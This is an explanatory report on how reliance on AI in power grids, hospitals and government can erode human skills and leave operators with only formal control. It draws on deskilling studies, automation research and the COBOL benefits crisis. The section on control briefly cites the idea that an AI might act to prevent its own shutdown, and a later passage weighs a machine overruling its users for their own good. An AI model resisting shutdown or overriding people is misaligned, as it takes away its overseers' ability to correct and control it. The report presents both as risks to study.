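# Embedding AI in Societal Infrastructure Without Human Enfeeblement or Loss of Control

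## What enfeeblement and loss of control mean

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, enfeeblement means the decline of human abilities, in individuals or a whole society, because AI does the work that exercised them. It is most worrying in critical functions, which are services whose interruption would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Examples include electricity grids, hospitals, transport, water, finance and much of government. If the people who run such a service forget how to do the work themselves, or never learn, they depend on the AI to keep working and to keep doing what they want. They can lose control of the service this way even if no person or AI tried to take it from them.

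### Formal and effective control

At a hypothetical regional grid company, an AI system has balanced electricity supply and demand from second to second for fifteen years, scheduling power stations, switching lines and responding to faults. The company's licence lets the shift supervisor turn the AI off whenever she sees fit, and the switch works. But the last engineers who balanced this grid by hand have retired, and their replacements have only ever watched the system do it. One January evening, the system begins switching lines in a way that looks wrong to the supervisor. If she turns it off, nobody on the shift can hold the grid steady until morning, and a few million people will probably lose their heating, so she leaves it on and telephones the vendor.

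The supervisor has full formal control, which is the legal authority and technical means to stop or redirect a system. She lacks effective control, which is the practical ability to do so with tolerable consequences and with people who know when and how. Knowing when matters as much as knowing how, since she isn't sure that the switching is wrong and no colleague has the experience to tell her. Effective control comes in degrees because it depends on how serious the consequences of intervening would be. On a mild Sunday in May, with little demand on the grid, she could use the same switch with much less fear.

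*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives two reasons why "just turn it off" suits simple machines but may fail for advanced AI. The system may be so embedded in a key function, such as food distribution, that shutting it down is politically impossible, or it may act to prevent people from shutting it down. Only the first reason applies in the control room. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that once AI is enmeshed in power grids, many people may not want to pay for an easy way to deactivate it, because that would itself put reliability at risk.

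*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that most writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. It offers a broader definition: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, for example, stays hungry. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, maintain a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, cope with disturbances, and keep the goals of the parts roughly in line with those of the whole. In the control room, the loop depends on the machine, and without the machine the staff lack the skill to handle a winter night's disturbances. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and with AI far short of superintelligence. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The supervisor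 may have lost control of tonight's switching while her government can still decide what replaces the system in ten years.

Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems, as long as people reliably get what they want. By that measure, the grid company looked in control every evening the lights stayed on. But the company can't know how reliable that outcome is until the AI fails or the staff stop trusting it, so a test of effective control has to cover what would happen with the AI switched off.

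### Where the idea of enfeeblement comes from

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", a Machine meets every human need while its users understand less and less of how it works. Their engineering knowledge shrinks to ritual, which does not stop the Machine from decaying. The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story near the end of *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that more than a hundred billion people have lived and that they have spent something like a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because each generation had to rebuild civilisation in its own minds or lose it. Machines that can use knowledge without us remove that need, which writing never did because people still had to understand the books. Any one person may then see no point in studying for years to acquire knowledge a machine already has, and if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses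 its autonomy. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons and expects the remedy to be more cultural than technical.

Critch and Krueger used the label "Type 2c: Human enfeeblement" for scenarios in which people become physically or mentally weaker as a result of help or interference from AI systems. They classed it as a hazardous social condition, alongside unsafe development races, because it could lead to catastrophe indirectly, if people and institutions with impaired judgement mismanaged the dangerous technologies, including AI, that earlier generations had left them. They did not claim that a decline was likely, but they wanted societies to track physical health, attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills so that any decline would be noticed.

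Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on competition than Russell does. In their account, firms that keep human staff lose to firms that don't, people hand over more functions for convenience, and the world becomes so fast and complicated that the only practical way to cope is to rely on AI even more. People lose the incentive to learn, and humanity ends up, in their phrase, "no longer in effective control". Schools and culture can do a good deal to change what individuals think worth learning, which is the problem Russell describes, but if competition is the cause, a firm that trains its people properly may go under unless the remedy binds its rivals too.

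Surveys of AI risk have since adopted the term. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" as one possible result of delegating key decisions to AI, within a wider category of lost agency and autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk, a gradual erosion of capability that results from individually rational choices. All of these are arguments about where incentives lead. How fast people lose a skill is a separate, experimental question.

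### Job loss, overreliance and disobedient machines

Critch and Krueger distinguish enfeeblement from unemployment, with which it is easily confused. Economic displacement, their Type 2b, is a loss of bargaining power. If autonomous companies could sustain an economy without people, people would have nothing to trade for influence over it. Enfeeblement is a loss of ability, and it can happen to people who are still employed on full pay. The invented control room, for example, has a complete shift on duty. Conversely, an engineer laid off last month can still balance a grid for a while.

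Enfeeblement differs from a single episode of overreliance. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading from an AI shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. She may still be able to read the scan herself, so a second look would catch the error. If she stops reading scans herself, she may lose that ability after some years, and there may be nobody left who can check the AI's reading.

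Enfeeblement can happen even when an AI doesn't resist control. Critch and Krueger list it among the possible side effects of *success* in the simplest alignment problem, building one AI system that faithfully serves one person. If the system serves well enough, its users hand it so many mental and physical tasks that their own capabilities atrophy. Russell grants that a properly designed machine might understand how much people value their competence and refuse to take over everything. But people could disagree with the machine and want the help anyway. It must then either give way and let their abilities decline, or overrule them for their own good, as a parent does by choosing not to tie a child's shoelaces. Both options are uncomfortable, and it isn't obvious that better engineering would provide another.

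The two dangers reinforce each other. People who can no longer do a job are less likely to notice when an AI starts doing it badly or against their interests. If this happens across many institutions at once, it could contribute to gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in its institutions.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

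Long before modern AI, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) clearly described how a control room loses its human backup. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to regard the human controller as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The controller keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

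Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced controller moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has monitored for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. A controller also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people running plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it. Someone who must take over suddenly lacks this knowledge, and has to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill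 than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. If the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made. She can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

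Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of monitors would make automation look safer than it was, because they relied on skills from running the plants by hand that their successors could not be expected to have. The first generation faces deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, while their successors face never-skilling, the failure to acquire it because the machine did the work they would have learned from. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which almost never needs a person, may require the most spending on training people. Some workers seem to have sensed this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift, or the staff would switch the process to manual.

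Bainbridge noted limits to her argument. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, a machine can shut itself down and nobody needs rare skills. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, people cannot respond in time, so the plant should not exist unless its automatic response is reliable. The ironies she described apply fully when people have to keep a system stable and have at least a few minutes to act. Much of the work of running a power grid or an intensive care ward is like this.

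### What AI does in infrastructure today

How close real services have come to the invented control room depends on what their AI does and what type of technology it is. A person still makes the decision, at least formally, when a system only forecasts demand or recommends an action, but not when the system itself opens a valve or switches a line. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in a workshop report from about 2024 that infrastructure companies had used AI for many years to make predictions and spot anomalies, mainly in cyber defence and business operations. Generative systems, which write text and code, and agents, which carry out actions on a user's instructions, are newer.

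Recent evidence on AI in electricity is mostly about planning and advice. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of innovation leaders at US utilities reported deploying or operationalising at least one AI application to manage interconnection demand, the requests from data centres and others to connect to the grid. This figure may well overstate the industry's use of AI, because National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups and surveyed people whose job is innovation. The same survey found that 84% of organisations needed more than a year to take a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026)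 reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support staff in real time, though this funding doesn't show that AI runs a grid.

AI that acts directly is easier to find among electricity customers. In a British pilot in December 2025, software from Emerald AI cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during a simulated strain on the grid. This result comes from the same release by National Grid Partners, which has invested in Emerald AI. Uptime Institute (2026) says emerging tools inside data centres are moving from monitoring to recommending actions, or even executing them through control systems, and that staff risk becoming passive supervisors. It adds that direct research on skill decay in the industry remains limited.

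AI is clearly present in the other sectors, but how much depends on it is less clear. In *Load-Bearing*, a December study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for core operations. They list disease diagnosis, safer transport and bank fraud alerts among its uses, and warn that pipes may run dry if an AI-enabled control system fails at a water utility. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes AI as embedded in US government operations and national defence. These statements describe a trend, but they do not establish how many hospitals, waterworks or tax offices would stop operating if their AI stopped working, or how many have language-model agents taking actions on their own.

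The predominance of advisory AI offers little reassurance, because it can erode people's skills even while their formal control is unchanged. Bainbridge warned that a person who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working out the answer. An organisation that later lets the system act directly may find that its staff had already lost the ability to do the work themselves.

### Who has to act

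The operator, the company or public body that runs the service, comes first because it buys the AI and decides how many people to train. It may be unclear who within the operator is responsible. One participant in the CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" passed among senior executives. The workshop report adds that poorer infrastructure providers have much less money and expertise to handle that risk.

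A regulator can set conditions before an AI system goes live and inspect it afterwards. Some of this work has begun in electricity. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that an industry research institute is leading utilities, technology companies, regulators and reliability bodies in developing common ways to assess AI, including how much autonomy it has, before it enters critical grid operations. New York has gone further and audited its utilities' use of AI, citing a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

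The state has to decide which functions must survive the loss of their AI, and either pay for the human capability that no single company has reason to keep or require companies to keep it. Pendleton and colleagues address their proposals to federal and state governments as well as to business, and want action before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. In the invented control room, all three contributed to the supervisor's predicament. The company let the practice lapse, the regulator checked that the switch worked but not whether anyone could run the grid after it was used, and no government had required that anyone be able to do so.

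## How fast people lose skills they hand to machines

The invented grid company had fifteen years to forget how to balance its grid by hand. If skills fade that slowly, a regulator has time to notice and the company has time to retrain people, but if they fade in three months, they may be gone before the first inspection. To measure how fast skills fade, researchers have to test people without the machine before and after they get used to it, and few have done so with modern AI. Some of the best data come from colonoscopy, because doctors repeat the same task many times and each procedure has a result researchers can count.

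### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which she finds at least one. It is a widely accepted measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. AI tools now analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a polyp, the broader class of growth that includes adenomas.

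Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done by the same 19 doctors. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If adenomas were equally common among patients in both periods, the doctors missed them in about 39 more patients in the second period than they would have at their earlier detection rate.

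These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. In the second period, they used AI for only about half of their procedures. If AI caused the fall, it did so very quickly.

The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The data fit anything from a small decline to the loss of more than a third of the original rate. The average number of adenomas per procedure also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of these. However, they were so rare that the study could easily have failed to detect a difference.

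### Why the cause is still open

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. One large change was that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. They had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had begun to hurry.

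Detection was also puzzlingly low on days when the AI was on. It was 25.3%, which is better than on days without AI but worse than the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had any AI. An earlier randomised trial of the same tool had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped in Poland, something else must have lowered detection on both kinds of day. The patients could have changed, or the doctors could have become less careful whether or not the AI was on. The Polish data can't separate these explanations.

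Chance may also account for part of the pattern. The two centres with the highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest falls, which regression to the mean could explain. A centre that has an unusually good autumn will tend to look worse in winter even if nothing about its doctors has changed. This is a weaker explanation of why rates fell at all four centres. The result also depends on very few people. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their patients account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. I wouldn't draw any conclusions about women from this, but it shows how much a few doctors can change the total.

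The Polish study had no comparison group. If detection had also fallen that winter at similar centres that never installed AI, AI would be an unlikely cause. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) grades the finding as a "signal", his label for results that rest on a single study or on designs open to confounding. Replying to letters in the journal, three of the Polish study's researchers likewise described it as designed to generate hypotheses and asked for trials that could show whether the effect is real.

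### A trial that took the AI away again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a different design at three Norwegian clinics. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first before they had AI, then with it, and finally after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

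| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their results in the first and last phases were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for who did each procedure. Without that adjustment, they seemed to have kept some of the gain, mostly because the doctors who had always found the most polyps did most of the procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors barely changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they could see neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

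This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of roughly two, so the trial could have missed a real loss of the kind the Polish study suggests. It left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and for the inexperienced group the first and last were about 17 months apart on average. These doctors were presumably getting better at colonoscopy during that time, which could have masked some loss. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors even while it was on. The researchers suggest that some may have disliked the tool and used it poorly, in which case they had little chance to come to depend on it.

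The two studies also covered different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if regular use of AI makes people less effective without it, and the effect wears off after they stop. The Polish situation is more relevant to critical functions, because when a grid's AI fails, the operators will have been using it hours earlier and won't have a few months to recover their old habits.

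A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after their hospital adopted AI and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. If unaided rates would otherwise have risen, a level rate could still reflect a loss of skill.

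### Forgetting, or looking less carefully

The doctors may have stopped looking as hard, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to a machine's recommendations become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. In one of the letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov similarly described doctors who wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the whole surface systematically.

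Attention probably returns faster than knowledge. Someone who has stopped searching carefully might start again after a reminder or a few weeks without the machine, which fits the Norwegian result. Someone who has forgotten how an industrial plant behaves has to learn it again. Bainbridge observed that people quickly recall only what they use often. This suggests that knowledge of rare faults would be among the first things operators forget, since even those who work entirely by hand seldom use it. The colonoscopy studies can't test this, because they measure one visual task that comes up constantly. They also don't measure how long relearning it would take. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

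People in aviation have worried about this for longer than people in medicine. The Polish team's reply to the letters cites *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. A pilot flying by hand has to move the controls smoothly, keep track of where the aircraft is, work out what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. She could keep one of these abilities while losing another, so an airline couldn't tell from a single grade for her flying what she needs to practise. The same goes for a grid operator, whose skills are nearly all mental.

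### Skills that people never learn

All 19 of the Polish doctors learned colonoscopy before they had AI, so their results could at most show deskilling. Testing for never-skilling requires people to learn something new with AI's help and then do it alone. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes the two and adds mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a faulty skill that looks like a real one. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked their accuracy.

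Two studies from outside medicine come closer to showing never-skilling, and *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises both. One of them, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), studied programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average, and afterwards they were worse at reading and debugging code on their own. Debugging is close to what a control-room operator does in an emergency, when she has to find out why something that usually works has stopped. People also need this skill to check code that an AI has written.

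Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school students who used an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more practice problems while they had the tutor, but after it was removed they scored lower than classmates who had never used it. Most of them had presumably not mastered the material beforehand, so this looks like never-skilling. Their better practice scores would have hidden it from a teacher.

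I find these two results more worrying for infrastructure than the Polish one, although neither involved anything like a control room. Both concern the early stages of learning, and neither shows that the gap lasts. A programmer who finds that she can't debug her own code may go and learn how, and a school student can catch up in other lessons, but an operator whose AI almost never fails may not discover the gap in her skills for years.

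The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring here too, because its inexperienced doctors were still learning when they got AI, and their unaided performance afterwards was no worse than before. But each of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, so the trial doesn't show what happens to trainees who have it from their first day. Tsim and colleagues give an anecdote that teachers in many fields will recognise, about a second-year hospital doctor whose AI-written notes were flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning in them.

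How fast never-skilling spreads through an organisation depends more on staff turnover than on memory. Suppose that 5% of a control room's staff leave each year and every replacement learns only to watch the AI. Half of the people who can run the grid by hand will be gone in 13 to 14 years, even if nobody who stays forgets anything. If 10% leave each year, this takes six to seven years. The existing staff could still do very well on tests for most of that time.

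Organisations lose skills to turnover sooner if they stop hiring beginners. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) gathers figures on entry-level work, mostly from the United States. Payroll data show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. On the job site Indeed, entry-level postings were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. The cause is disputed, and the OECD thinks the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". These figures don't measure skill directly, but people who are never hired can't learn on the job, whatever the reason.

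### The case that deskilling is harmless

People have handed many skills to machines and miss few of them. Few adults can do long division quickly, and almost nobody thinks engineering is worse for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on checking that the camera has seen the whole bowel, or on deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong.

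This seems right to me as a general account of tools, but the letter goes too far in claiming that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. Budzyń and colleagues measured only what the doctors found, and nothing they measured clearly improved. Nobody has yet shown that the doctors' attention went somewhere more useful.

A blunter version of the argument is that only results matter. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, put it as "who cares if more cancer is identified". A Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, provides good evidence for this view. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. A patient in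 that trial had good reason to prefer a radiologist with AI, even if using it might weaken the radiologist's unaided skill.

Some rough arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points while it is on. Suppose that the Polish result is entirely real and AI costs doctors 6 points whenever it is off. Patients would still come out ahead on average as long as the AI worked more than about 43% of the time. In practice it would work nearly always, so a hospital that refused it in order to protect its doctors' skills would probably find fewer adenomas overall. (The 8 points may be too generous. Several studies of everyday practice have found no benefit, and if doctors in the trials' comparison groups had themselves lost skill, the AI would look better than it is.)

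The arithmetic works because colonoscopies are separate from one another. If the AI is off on Tuesday, doctors miss adenomas in a few of that day's patients, and some patients could wait until Wednesday. Electricity supply can't be postponed like this. When a power grid's AI fails and nobody can take over, the loss is greater than 6 points of performance on that day's work and can outweigh years of slightly better operation. Failures may also strike many places at once. The expert who asked who cares then answered that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

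Calculators are a poor guide to this for the same reason. They hardly ever fail, they are cheap to replace, and a person with a rough sense of numbers can usually tell when she has pressed the wrong key. Losing long division is harmless because people don't need it to check a calculator, but a programmer who lets AI write her code may lose the skill she needs to check it. Van de Sande and colleagues also mention autopilot as a successful skill transfer, an awkward choice because the Polish authors use aviation as an example of automation eroding skill.

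The most hopeful objection is that AI can also teach skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily have produced the result. The Norwegian researchers had expected doctors to keep their gains after the AI was removed, but didn't find that they did. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that AI has to weaken its users. The tutor that left students worse off had no safeguards, and a tutor that made them work out the answers might do better. But infrastructure companies may not pay for a system that makes their staff work harder.

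### Control rooms over several years

Answering the original question for grid or water operators would take a quite different study from any of these. It would test the same people without AI before they began using it and about once a year afterward, and do the same at similar sites that had not adopted it. It would have to use a simulator, because the situations that matter are too rare to measure on the job. An operator may go a whole career without having to restart a grid after a total blackout. An endoscopist, by contrast, sees an adenoma in roughly one patient in four, so a few hundred procedures are enough to estimate a detection rate.

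Almost all measurements so far cover short periods and simple tasks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing AI research is mostly short-term or correlational and doesn't establish a persistent decline once the assistance is gone. One of the longer experiments it describes followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written. That result concerns memory for a text, and applying it to an operator's knowledge of a substation would be a stretch.

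AI researchers have shown little interest in filling the gap. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, even though these conferences publish a great deal of research on AI safety. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and work on human skill is more likely to appear in medical or psychology journals.

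Without measurements, we have to rely on opinions. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already observe deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. They may be right, but people are poor judges of skill, including their own. In one study that Tsim and colleagues describe, at least 95% of first-year medical students overestimated how well they had examined a simulated patient. A manager who sees only AI-assisted work is even less able to judge what her staff could do without AI.

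The obstacle to better data is mostly cost and inconvenience. A utility would have to take skilled people off shift and test them in a simulator, and it might not welcome the results. It would also have to start soon. The Polish researchers could make their comparison only because the centres had records from before the AI arrived. Once a control room has used AI for several years and its older staff have retired, the company can't measure how much skill it has lost because it has no earlier performance to compare against.

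## Choosing which human skills to keep

Keeping staff in practice without their AI costs even more than testing them, and no utility can afford to do it for every task it has automated. Each utility has to decide which skills would be most harmful to lose, preferably while some of its staff still have them.

### From critical functions to skills

The research organisation RAND proposes pilot programmes that document critical functions, map the processes behind them and identify the skills those processes require. A company that uses AI also has to mark where AI already does the work.

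RAND sees no need for a new definition of "critical", because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed 55 critical functions of government and business in its 2019 *National Critical Functions Set*. The functions are grouped under "connect", "distribute", "manage" and "supply", and include transmitting electricity, carrying cargo by rail and providing cable access.

An entry like "Transmit Electricity" is too broad to show whom to train. CISA has since split the functions into smaller parts. *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021), by the then head of the agency's risk centre, reports 294 primary sub-functions, 1,059 secondary ones and 3,319 in total. The breakdown covers systems, processes, technologies, assets, components and governance, but it has no layer for jobs or skills. "Skilled labor dependence" appears only in a separate list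 of vulnerabilities, so anyone using the breakdown has to add the jobs and skills themselves.

At the invented grid company, transmitting electricity involves forecasting demand, scheduling power stations, balancing supply and demand, switching lines and restarting the grid after a blackout. For each task, the company would record who used to do it, whether AI now advises or acts, and when a person last did it unaided. It would also need to add two skills that a map of daily work tends to leave out: recognising when the AI is doing a task badly, and knowing enough about the grid to specify a replacement for the AI system.

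### Ranking the skills

The first criterion is how much harm an interruption would cause. Kolasky suggests asking which outcome the country cannot tolerate, then setting a threshold, such as 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours or over $500 million in business losses. With a threshold in place, anyone who calls a skill critical must explain what would happen without it.

The time before harm begins can range from seconds on a grid to weeks in a benefits office. The company then has to judge how likely it is that one fault or event will disable many systems at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If every regional grid runs the same vendor's model, a bad update could stop them all on the same evening. The company should also list the available substitutes, which might be a second AI, older automatic equipment, staff from a neighbouring company, or doing without for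 a while. The last factor is rebuild time, which is how long it would take to restore a lost human capability to a usable level.

The criteria should be considered together, not scored from one to five and added up, because the answers depend on one another. A neighbour's engineers are a substitute only if the neighbour's AI is still working. A long rebuild time hardly matters if a crude substitute will do indefinitely. The most useful comparison is between the time needed to rebuild the skill and how long people can manage without it, including any extra time the substitutes provide. If rebuilding takes longer, and the harm is serious, the company has to keep the skill rather than rely on rebuilding it later.

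The table applies this to the invented company. All the times are made up.

| Task | When harm begins | Substitute if the AI fails everywhere | Rebuild time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing supply and demand | Within minutes | None for more than an hour | 2 years | Keep a practised team |
| Restarting after a blackout | At once | None | 3 years | Keep a practised team |
| Recognising unsafe switching | While the AI is running | An independent alarm, for some faults | 2 years | Keep on every shift |
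| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Within a day | Last week's figures | 1 month | Keep written instructions |
| Finding the cheapest mix of power stations | Fuel bills rise within days | A fixed, more expensive schedule | 1 year | Let it go |

The company can let the last skill go even though it takes a year to rebuild, because losing it for a year would only waste fuel. Recognising unsafe switching differs from the other skills because people need it before an outage, while everything appears to work. A company that ranked skills only by what happens when the AI stops would overlook it.

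### How long rebuilding took in two real cases

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, weekly unemployment claims in New Jersey rose from about 9,000 to 206,000 in two weeks, according to Government Technology's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders*. The state's benefits system used COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many universities had stopped teaching decades earlier. Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew it. According to RAND, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep benefits running.

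New Jersey may not have been short of COBOL programmers. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that the state still employed people who knew COBOL, and that its chief technology officer said the difficulty was scaling up the computer infrastructure. Bill Hinshaw had a business reason to blame a shortage, since his company finds work for veteran COBOL programmers, but he said in Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* that the old mainframe had processed every claim it received and that the website in front of it had failed. According to Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), a blog post by a contractor that builds government websites, New Jersey never hired any COBOL developers.

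The national evidence gives more support to RAND's version. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, writes that some programmers came out of retirement, but too few. He compared states that still used COBOL for benefits with states that had modernised. The share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and card spending fell by 2.8 points more. Navarrete treats COBOL as a marker of an old system in general, so these figures don't isolate the effect of missing programmers. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had fewer long delays than the others, so an inspection based on ordinary years would not have revealed the problem.

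Learning COBOL is probably the quick part of rebuilding the skill. A director at Micro Focus, which sells mainframe software, told Communications of the ACM that retraining people who know modern languages is relatively straightforward. But Wisconsin's benefits system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years, and a newcomer who knew COBOL would still have to work out what those programmers had done. In June 2020, Wisconsin was still processing claims from March. Three months is a short time to rebuild a technical skill, but it is too long for people who need their benefits to pay the next month's rent.

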